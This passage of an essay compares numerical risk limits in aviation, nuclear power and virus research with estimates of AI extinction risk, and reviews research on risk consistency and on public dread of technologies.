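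Frey, Duncan and Weber (2020), in *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference*, reached a similar result with DOSPERT answers from 3,123 American adults. A model with only a general factor fitted the data badly. In the model they preferred, the general factor accounted for about 17 percent of the total variation, and the domains accounted for considerably more.

The largest recent study, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives less support to the idea of a single trait. It combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people and found an average correlation of 0.17 between two measures. The average was 0.41 between two questions about willingness to take risks, but only about 0.1 or less between measures of different types.

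The table converts some of these correlations into the chance that someone bolder than average on one measure is also bolder than average on the other. Two unrelated measures would give 50 percent. The conversion assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

| Study | Measures compared | Correlation | Chance of being bolder than average on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einav and colleagues | Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.77 | 78% |
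| Einav and colleagues | Health and drug insurance | 0.55 | 69% |
| Bagaïni and colleagues | Two questions about willingness to take risks | 0.41 | 63% |
| Bagaïni and colleagues | Any two measures, on average | 0.17 | 55% |
| Einav and colleagues | Health insurance and retirement account | 0.06 | 52% |

People's behaviour also depends on more than their attitude to risk. Bagaïni and colleagues note that owning a car gives people more opportunity to drive dangerously, and that reports of drinking may reflect addiction. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, a preregistered study, therefore asked people how attracted they were to risks in six domains, separately from how often they took them. A general liking for risk was a poor guide to how often people took risks.

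Smoking often comes up in arguments about consistency. *HEXACO Personality Traits and Risky Choices in Hypothetical Financial Lotteries* describes research by Hanoch and colleagues in which smokers were more likely than non-smokers to take other health risks, but no more likely to take risks in other domains. Frey and colleagues, however, found that their general factor extended to smoking. Even so, we can infer little from the fact that somebody smokes about how they will, or should, feel about AI.

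### What consistency can demand of people with limited time

None of this shows that uneven risk-taking is reasonable, since it could be a common mistake, like errors in arithmetic. On the traditional ideal, a rational person bases every decision on one coherent ranking of everything they might choose. Such a person could still accept very different probabilities of harm, as the threshold formula shows, but their choices would be consistent with one another.

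Nobody could fully meet this ideal of coherent choice. Risks interact, so a person who has just taken on a large mortgage may have good reason to buy more health insurance. To be perfectly coherent, people would have to compare whole combinations of decisions. The five insurance choices at Alcoa alone allowed 270 combinations, and thirty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a billion.

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon argued that theories of rationality should account for the limits on people's time and ability to reason, an approach known as bounded rationality. He suggested that people often stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. Later researchers, including the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, developed a more exact standard called resource rationality. By this standard, people should use the method of deciding that gives the best results after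 subtracting the value of the time and effort it takes. If a rule of thumb saves someone an hour of thought they value at $30 and leads to choices that are only $5 worse on average, they should use the rule.

On this standard, separate rules for separate domains can be sensible. A person might board any plane that a licensed airline flies, never drive after drinking and keep their savings in a broad mix of shares. The airline rule works because regulators and engineers have already studied the danger, so the passenger doesn't have to. The three rules may trade safety against other goods at different rates, but working out a common rate could take more effort than it's worth. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* uses a simulation to explore how attitudes to risk could arise from learning in different environments. That might explain where such habits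 come from, but a habit that suited one environment can still lead to bad decisions in another.

Limited time does not excuse every conflict, however. Suppose a household has a $1,000 deductible on both its home and its car, and a 5 percent chance of a claim on each. It pays $100 a year to halve the deductible on the home but refuses to pay $20 to halve the one on the car. If it halved the car deductible instead of the home deductible, it would face the same odds of the same total losses and save $80 a year. Under both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory, it should switch. The household might reasonably have missed this if comparing the policies would have taken a whole evening. But once a friend points it out, switching takes almost no effort, and the household needs some other reason to refuse.

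A consistency argument about AI can do what the friend does if it identifies a real conflict. To find one, a critic has to know what the other person believes about each risk and what they get in return for taking it. Someone who flies often and fears AI may think a plane crash is extremely unlikely and an AI catastrophe is not. Their attitude to risk could be the same in both cases, and the critic would be disagreeing with them about the probabilities. If a smoker wants to quit but can't, their smoking doesn't show what level of risk they think is acceptable.

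Resource rationality also implies that some people should think more carefully than others, because thinking is worth more when the stakes are high and the answer could change what happens. A passenger can leave plane safety to specialists, and someone with no influence over AI may have little to gain from working out exactly how much risk they would accept. The head of an AI company or a minister responsible for regulating AI can't defend a snap judgment in the same way, because the harm from a mistake could far outweigh the time needed to think the question through.

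## How much risk do aviation, nuclear power and dangerous virus research allow?

Ministers and company heads who have to decide how much AI risk to accept could start with the limits that other dangerous industries already follow. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations have set numerical risk thresholds. The governments that oversee research on dangerous viruses have not, and neither have most AI companies. These thresholds are easy to misquote because each limits a particular harm over a particular unit of exposure.

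### Aircraft

Aviation's best-known limit is a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that US guidance applies this limit to any failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. The limit applies to each "failure condition" separately, such as the loss of all power to the flight controls, though people sometimes mistake it for the permitted chance of a crash.

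Regulators arrived at the number by working backwards from the accident record. According to the aviation training company Sassofia (2024), experience showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and about 10 percent of those came from failure conditions. If new aircraft were to do no worse, all such failures together could cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last step, which assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident:

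(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion per hour.

So the figure combines an old accident rate with a guessed round number. It corresponds to the official term "extremely improbable", which Sassofia explains as meaning so unlikely that nobody expects the failure to happen during the operational life of all aircraft of one type.

No manufacturer could prove such a low rate by flying. After a number of hours without a failure, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that the hourly failure rate is below three divided by that number. Proving the rate would therefore take three billion such hours. If an average flight lasts two and a half hours, all the world's airlines would take about thirty years to fly that long. Engineers instead combine the known failure rates of parts and check whether a single event could disable several parts at once.

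Even in aviation, some dangers don't fit this method. The current US guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), exempts certain cabin safety equipment because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine a probability. For that equipment, the FAA instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

The one-in-a-billion limit also does not cover many causes of crashes, including most pilot errors, so the accident record is a better measure of passengers' risk. MIT News reported a worldwide risk of one death per 13.7 million passenger boardings in 2018–2022, down from one per 7.9 million in the previous decade and one per 350,000 in 1968–1977. Harris's plane, which has a ten percent chance of crashing, is more than a million times as dangerous as a real airliner.

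The newest figures are slightly worse. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) lists seven for 2024 and one for 2023. Its measure of fatality risk rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*. The 2025 figure is about one in six million, compared with a five-year average of one in 8.3 million. Two crashes, one in India and one in Washington, accounted for 77 percent of the deaths on board in 2025, so a single year is weak evidence of a trend. A study of US data described in McDowell News' *FLYING HIGH, LOW RISK* found 1.1 deaths per 100 billion miles on commercial flights and 690 in cars and other light vehicles.

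### Nuclear power

Koessler and colleagues report that in Britain, a nuclear plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep making the plant safer until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

These limits grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, which led the Health and Safety Executive to publish *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* in 1988. The executive's officials compared nuclear risks with those that people already ran, such as a Briton's yearly chance of dying on the roads, which was roughly one in 10,000. Hansson's objection to arguments based only on the size of a risk applies here, since a driver gets a journey in return for the risk. The British rule partly answers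 the objection, because even if a plant is safer than the roads, its operator must also show that no reasonable improvement remains.

Britain is stricter about larger accidents. The Office for Nuclear Regulation sets each site a limit of one in 100,000 a year for the chance of an accident that would kill 100 or more people, and an objective of one in 10 million.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals in 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Under these goals, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident for someone living near a plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. Similarly, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Other accidents then killed about one American in 2,000 each year, so the first goal limits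 the risk to about one in two million a year.

Engineers can't easily check a reactor design against a neighbor's chance of death, so the commission also uses a simpler benchmark. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) gives it as fewer than one large core meltdown per reactor in 10,000 years. A country with 100 reactors that only just met it could expect a meltdown every century. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years. This record is a reason to distrust very small calculated frequencies, though it doesn't show that today's American reactors miss the benchmark, since the NRC never licensed a reactor like Chernobyl's.

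In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules within eighteen months, complaining that it had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the cost. He also told the commission to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation do harm in proportion to the dose. This could loosen the safety goals without changing their numbers. If regulators decide that small doses are harmless, they will predict fewer cancer deaths from the same accident, and a plant that once missed the cancer goal could meet it.

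### Enhanced viruses and mirror bacteria

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work would help scientists recognize dangerous mutations in nature. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic.

In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk that laboratory research on dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. American high-containment laboratories had reported four worker infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this rate by the chance that one infected worker would set off widespread transmission, which they put at between 5 and 60 percent. This gave a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance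 of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did the work. They then factored in how many people such a flu might infect and kill, and calculated between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that accident data from ordinary high-containment laboratories did not apply to the Rotterdam laboratory, which had extra physical barriers, vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone exposed. Fouchier calculated that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

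The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier was right that better laboratories should have fewer accidents. But getting a figure as low as his requires multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, which is valid only if they fail independently. One human error can defeat several at once. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that one of its laboratories had accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it to another laboratory, where nobody had reason to expect a dangerous virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is also weak, because it depends on only four infections, none of them with an enhanced flu virus.

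The US government has never settled the dispute with a number. Under the framework it adopted in 2017, reviewers were to judge whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. A stricter policy was about to take effect in May 2025 when President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a replacement was ready. His order defined that research by what an experiment might do, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, and set no maximum chance of an accident. He asked for the new policy within 120 days, but the White House missed that deadline.

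Scientists have gone further in the case of mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. Proteins and DNA can have two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life uses the same form of each, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such bacteria and that natural predators might be unable to eat them. An escaped strain could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought the technology was at least a decade away, and said that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

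They gave no probability for such a disaster, and the threshold formula suggests why they didn't need one. Most of the expected medical benefits come from individual mirror molecules, which chemists can make without a living mirror cell. Creating the bacteria would therefore add little benefit while risking an enormous loss, so even a very small chance of disaster would be too high.

### Converting the units

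Suppose Hubinger's estimate is exactly ten percent over ten years and the yearly chance h stays constant. Humanity then has to survive ten years in a row, so

(1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.9, which gives h = 1.05 percent a year.

Dividing by the number of years is close enough here, but it understates the annual risk when the total probability is large. Williams's 70 percent within three years implies 33 percent a year, whereas dividing by three gives only 23 percent.

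A year has 8,760 hours, so Hubinger's figure works out to a risk of about 1.2 in a million per hour. That is 1,200 times the aviation limit of one in a billion, but the comparison means very little. The aviation limit covers one of about 100 possible failures in one aircraft during an hour of flight, while Hubinger's figure covers every route to extinction, for everyone on Earth, during an hour of calendar time. The world's airlines fly roughly 97 million hours a year. If every aircraft had 100 possible failures, each as likely as the limit allows, they would cause about ten crashes a year.

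A fairer unit is an exposed person's chance of dying in a given year. The table gives both limits and estimates in this unit, with each long-term estimate spread evenly over its period.

| Risk | Kind of figure | One person's chance of death in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident, prompt death of a US neighbor | Official goal | 1 in 2 million |
| British nuclear plant, "broadly acceptable" | Official limit | 1 in 1 million |
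| Twenty airline flights | Record, 2021–2025 | 1 in 420,000 |
| AI extinction, superforecasters (0.38% by 2100) | Estimate | 1 in 20,000 |
| British nuclear plant, "unacceptable" above this | Official limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| One laboratory-year of enhanced flu research | Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate | 1 in 3.6 million to 1 in 5,000 |
| AI extinction, Hubinger (10% in ten years) | Estimate | 1 in 95 |

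If Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure were right, a single flu laboratory would expose everyone in the world to twice the maximum risk that Britain allows a nuclear plant to impose on its neighbors. Hubinger's estimate is about 100 times the same British limit. Spreading the risk evenly over the years is only a convenience, since someone who expects superintelligent AI in 2032 may think that this year's risk is close to zero. The table also ignores how many people would die together, so a death in a plane crash counts the same as a death in the end of humanity. Regulators who set a stricter limit for accidents with 100 deaths clearly think that the total matters.

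### Stuart Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has tried to work out a limit for extinction risk. He argues that if society accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow" (quoted in Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*).

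Russell reached a similar figure by a different argument in testimony for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said the risk from AI should be no worse than "the background risk that we face from asteroids and so on", as quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He thought people would accept a risk close to one in 100 million per year.

The New World's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives an accepted meltdown risk of one in a million a year, ten times higher than in Whitworth's interview, but the same extinction limit of one in 100 million. By its figures, AI exceeds that limit by a factor of ten million. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 webinar, repeats the limit of one in 100 million. But Russell told Handelsblatt (2026) in the same month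 that the acceptable level for extinction would presumably be zero. The interviewer objected that societies don't insist on zero risk from weapons that could destroy whole nations. Russell conceded the point but added that governments work hard to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands, whereas AI companies spread their technology as fast as they can.

The factor of ten million comes from dividing ten percent by one in 100 million, but the limit is a yearly risk and the ten percent is not. If the ten percent covers a decade, the yearly risk is about one percent and the factor is about one million. If it covers a century, the factor is about 100,000. These two factors match the range in Whitworth's interview only if the limit is one in 100 million. With a limit of one in a billion, both would be ten times larger.

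The meltdown figures are a shaky starting point. The NRC's benchmark is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, 1,000 times looser than the number Whitworth quotes. The makers of several recent reactors calculate meltdown risks below one in a million, but a manufacturer's calculation for a new design doesn't show the most risk society will accept. If Russell started from the NRC's benchmark and tightened it by the same factor of 10 to 100, his limit for extinction risk would be between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

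The factor of 10 to 100 also needs justification, since extinction is far more than 100 times as bad as a meltdown. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an industrial accident that kills 50 people as intolerable if its probability is above one in 5,000 a year. That allows 0.01 expected deaths a year. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from an event that would kill eight billion people would limit its probability to one in 800 billion a year, 8,000 times stricter than Russell's limit. Asteroids alone pose a greater risk than that. It's hard to see how anyone could show that a technology used worldwide met such a limit, which suggests that rules for local accidents can't simply be scaled up to extinction.

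The comparison with asteroids is more promising, because a limit set at that level would keep AI from adding much to the dangers humanity already faces. But the limit depends on which natural dangers count. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of extinction from asteroids and comets at about one in a million per century, equivalent to Russell's figure of one in 100 million per year. Ord's estimate for all natural causes, mostly supervolcanoes, was 100 times higher, or one in a million per year. A critic could also say that people live with the risk from asteroids because they have little choice, which doesn't show that they would accept the same risk from a company.

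American nuclear policy suggests an answer to that critic. The NRC allows reactors to add 0.1 percent to the risks of ordinary life, not to double them. Applying the same rule to Ord's figure for all natural causes gives one in a billion per year, which is at the strict end of Russell's range. So Russell's number is defensible, but this rule supports it better than the meltdown argument does.

The exact limit hardly matters to someone who agrees with Hubinger, because a risk of one percent a year would be 10,000 times too high even if the limit were one in a million. The superforecasters' estimate of about one in 20,000 a year is 50 times that limit, but it would meet the British limit of one in 10,000 for an individual. People with a low p(doom) therefore have a reason to argue over the threshold. They may also say that all these limits leave out AI's potential benefits.

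### Why AI companies limit capabilities instead

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions. They could choose what the thresholds would measure, and most chose capabilities. A capability threshold describes something an AI system can do, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A system that reaches it needs stronger safeguards, whatever the estimated probability of an attack.

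Koessler and colleagues explain the appeal of capability thresholds. Developers can test whether a system gives useful instructions for making a pathogen far more easily than they can estimate how many people would use those instructions to kill. A company that had to keep its estimated risk below a fixed number would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Still, Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use that decision to help choose which capabilities call for safeguards.

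Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to add at most 10 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts think that five groups a year would attempt one, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the system and a 4 in 100,000 chance with it. The system then adds 15 in 100,000, one and a half times the limit, so the developer needs safeguards that prevent at least a third of the increase. But every input is close to a guess. If there were fifty groups instead of five, the safeguards would have to prevent more than 90 percent of the increase.

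Russell criticizes companies that say they cannot comply with any requirement on risk. In the webinar that Stellar Moments summarizes, Russell imagined an aviation industry that bred giant birds to carry passengers and told the FAA that it could offer no guarantees, because nobody knew how the birds worked. The FAA's treatment of evacuation equipment shows that a regulator can regulate without a probability when it can't determine one. But the FAA knows from decades of accidents which designs help people get out, and developers have no such record for an AI system that escapes human control.

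Many thresholds also measure "marginal risk", the danger a system adds to what people could already do without it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold for weapons, which requires "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. This is sensible up to a point, since withholding information that is already in every library protects nobody. But the baseline moves as new systems are released. If ten systems in a row each raise the chance of an attack by 10 percent over the one before, every developer can call its own contribution modest, yet the chance of an attack ends up 2.6 times as high as at the start. The same evaluation gave that company's framework 7 percent for setting a risk tolerance because it never stated how much risk the company would accept.

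As of 2026, AI standards have not filled the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems and that new safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories are to define risk tiers by what a model can do, but they need not estimate probabilities. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described the thresholds in use as "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". It presents the American rules for dual-use biology as the most technically mature attempt to govern dangerous capabilities by thresholds, though those rules, too, mostly list worrying kinds of experiment.

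*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers and companies should not choose the acceptable failure rate themselves, and calls for structured public deliberation on it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. Through NDTV, Russell asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk "for each type of consequence". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests, for example, that a government-run AI project might tolerate less risk of an irreversible loss of control than of a dangerous concentration of power. It also says that nobody can yet make a full safety case for systems significantly more advanced than today's. A regulator who set such a limit now would therefore have no reliable way to check whether a developer had met it.

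## Are dread, unfamiliarity and lack of control biases or good reasons?

Many people fear a nuclear reactor more than the drive to work, although the drive is much more likely to kill them. Some critics think the fear of AI is similar, a dread of something new and powerful that has little to do with the odds of harm. If so, people should correct for it. But people may also dread a hazard because of features that a death count leaves out, and some of those features could be relevant differences between AI and the risks people accept.

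### What Starr inferred from behavior

The engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on commercial nuclear power, tried to use accident statistics to work out how much risk the public would accept. Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) assumes that society has arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and danger "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If that is true, a decades-old activity is about as dangerous as people are willing to let it be. Economists call this method revealed preference, because it infers what people want from what they do.

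Starr estimated each activity's chance of death per hour of exposure and its yearly benefit in dollars. He measured the benefit of a voluntary activity, such as skiing or private flying, by how much participants spent on it, and the benefit of an involuntary one, such as living with electric power, by its estimated contribution to people's incomes. At the same level of benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones.

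Rough American figures from the late 1960s show how such a large factor can arise. About 55,000 of the country's 200 million people died on the roads each year. If the average person spent an hour a day in a vehicle, that was one death per 1.3 million hours. Starr counted four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt power station, and the country had the equivalent of about 300 such stations, so electricity caused about 1,200 deaths a year. Because everyone lived with electricity day and night, that was one death per 1.5 billion hours. An hour on the road was therefore about 1,100 times as dangerous as an hour of living with electricity, though road accidents killed only about 46 times as many people a year. The remaining factor of 24 comes from counting all 24 hours of the day as exposure to electricity but only one as exposure to the road.

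Behavior also reveals preferences only if people know the risks and have other options. Many smokers in 1969 had taken up the habit before they knew that it caused cancer, and a worker who lives far from any bus route has to drive. Starr's method counts a risk as acceptable simply because nobody has removed it yet. It can't show which feature of a risk people care about, since voluntary activities also tend to be more familiar, easier to control and less likely to kill many people at once. A century of accidents may have shown how much danger people will tolerate from cars, but trial and error can't set a limit for a technology whose worst accident has never happened.

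*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) explains that Starr thought technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave the decision to others. He also held that people's acceptance of a risk is inseparable from how they perceive it.

### Asking people instead

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues tried a more direct method in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They surveyed 76 people in Eugene, Oregon, who were members of the League of Women Voters or their spouses. The survey asked them to judge the risks or benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how safe each would have to be to be acceptable. Participants thought many were too dangerous as they stood, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society has already settled on acceptable levels of risk.

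Participants also rated each risk on nine seven-point scales. They judged how voluntary and how new the risk was, how soon death followed, how much control the people exposed had over it, how well those people understood it, and how well scientists did. They also judged whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people could think about it calmly or felt dread, and how often an accident would be fatal.

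Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis to summarise them with a few underlying dimensions. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic described the two that became standard, based on a longer list of 81 hazards. Hazards high in the first, "dread", seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in how their risks and benefits are shared. Hazards high in the second, "unknown risk", seem new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science.

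Nuclear power was near the extreme on both dread and unknown risk. Commercial aviation was fairly high in dread but low in unknown risk, because crashes are terrible but immediate and well understood. The plane in Harris's question therefore resembles AI in the scale of the accident but not in how unfamiliar the risk is.

The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The two groups almost agreed on commercial aviation, which League members ranked 17th and experts ranked 16th. When the researchers asked how many Americans each item would kill in an average year, League members gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list. They expected it to kill far more people in a disastrous year, and they seem to have had such a year in mind when they called it risky.

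When researchers repeated the 1978 study with Americans almost forty years later, the order of the risks had hardly changed, and dread mattered even more than before. There is less support for the division into two dimensions, dread and unknown risk. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks. One dimension, which mostly reflected dread, explained far more of the variation than any other, and a risk's position on it correlated at 0.82 with how risky people thought it was. The second dimension explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth, and ratings of novelty were tied at least as closely to the first dimension as to the second. *Public health crisis as a stress test*, which covers American attitudes to COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines, also reports that the nine rating scales did not always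 group into dread and unknown risk.

The evidence is also somewhat circular. One of the scales directly measures whether people dread a risk, so it isn't surprising that people dread the things they call risky. The ratings describe people's reactions well, but they don't show whether those reactions are reasonable.

### Where AI falls

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers to rate seven digital hazards on scales like Slovic's. About half of them worked in information technology (IT). The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, for five of the hazards.

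| Hazard | Perceived risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Participants rated generative AI as one of the least risky hazards, although it was by far the least familiar and its dread score was about average for the list. Those who felt more dread of it also tended to rate it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but those who found it more unfamiliar did not (−0.05), so at least in this group, unfamiliarity alone did not make it seem riskier. The questionnaire described generative AI as tools like ChatGPT that produce text and images, so participants were probably not thinking about extinction.

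People seem to treat extinction as a separate subject from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, whose answers about existential and immediate risks formed two different factors. According to a summary by DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, people worried more about immediate harms such as job losses and discrimination than about threats to humanity. If dread of catastrophe determined people's views of AI, one would expect them to worry more about the threats to humanity.

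*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked people in Germany to rate many possible AI developments. PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* reports that perceived benefits and risks together explained over 96 percent of the variation in how people valued each development, with benefits counting for more. The perceived likelihood of a development made no significant difference. Someone can reasonably think that a robot war would be terrible and also that it will never happen, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that people ignore probability. They would be making a mistake only if they ignored it when deciding what to do about the risk.

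Some research assumes where AI belongs on Slovic's map. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which analyzes survey data from the Pew Research Center, describes AI as "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability" before turning to the data. The Italian ratings support the claim about novelty. But AI ranges from spelling checkers to systems that could outwit their makers, and no single point on the map is likely to fit them all.

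### Sunstein against Slovic and Kahan

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks much of this pattern is error. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), his review of Slovic's work, concludes that sensible law will follow "statistical evidence, not ordinary people". One error is to judge how common a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, so that a televised disaster seems likelier than a disease that gets little coverage. Another is to ignore probability altogether once an outcome is frightening enough.

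Experiments support the second charge. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a possible loss. To avoid a $20 penalty, people would typically pay $1 if the chance of losing the money was 1 percent and $18 if it was 99 percent. To avoid a painful electric shock, they would pay $7 and $10 at the same probabilities. The shock was 99 times more likely in the second case, but people would pay less than 50 percent more to avoid it. Reason's *Fear Factor* describes an experiment by Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser in which students would pay four times more to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional account of cancer. Part of that increase might be reasonable, since the account may have taught some students how bad cancer can be, but that would not justify paying about the same whatever the probability.

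In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein argues that people are sometimes too afraid and sometimes neglect serious dangers. According to the Cultural Cognition Project (2016), his remedy was to move decisions to expert agencies protected from political pressure.

Slovic drew a different lesson from his data, writing in 1987 that there was "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes. The experts mostly ranked the items by annual deaths. The League members who feared nuclear power did not overestimate its deaths in an ordinary year, but they took more than deaths into account when they judged its risk. The review *High impact low probability events* makes the same point about lay people in general, who also consider whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe, can be controlled or threatens future generations.

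In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, calls Sunstein's theory the "irrational weigher model" and contrasts it with a "rational weigher" model, in which people balance costs and benefits sensibly. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues reject both models and argue that people judge risks by what those risks mean for their vision of a good society. Someone who values free enterprise may play down the danger of a factory because the remedy would be regulation, while someone who resents the power of large companies may see the same factory as dangerous. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic wrote that a genuine commitment to democracy "forbids simply dismissing such perceptions". Sunstein replied that cultural differences are a product of limited rationality, in part because people pick up beliefs from those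 around them.

Sunstein has the stronger argument about facts. A person's values can make a reactor accident matter more without making it more likely. If an egalitarian and an individualist disagree about how often reactors leak, at least one of them is wrong, and we have reason to trust both less because their disagreement follows their politics. Slovic has the stronger argument about what to measure. The League members' low estimates of deaths show that correcting people's statistics would not necessarily change their minds, though they don't show that the members were right to fear a disastrous year.

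An experiment on nuclear power shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* describes a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only figures for its calculated risk, not its name. On Sunstein's view, the name set off an irrational dread. But people who saw the name may have doubted the figures, perhaps because they remembered Chernobyl or distrusted the industry. They would then have been disagreeing about the probability, perhaps reasonably.

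It is hard to defer to experts on AI risk because they disagree. The academic AI experts in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the public did. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a ten percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions. When these experts chose their three greatest concerns, the category of weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent picked it. Sunstein's advice to follow statistical evidence works well for pesticides and aircraft, but it gives little guidance on an event for which there are no statistics.

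### Road deaths after September 2001

The standard example of dread causing deaths comes from the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many Americans avoided flying and some of them drove instead. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2004 that this led to 353 extra deaths on US roads in the last three months of 2001, more than the 246 passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes. He later estimated about 1,600 extra deaths for the full year after the attacks. The economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, who allowed for weather, long-term trends and other influences, estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all.

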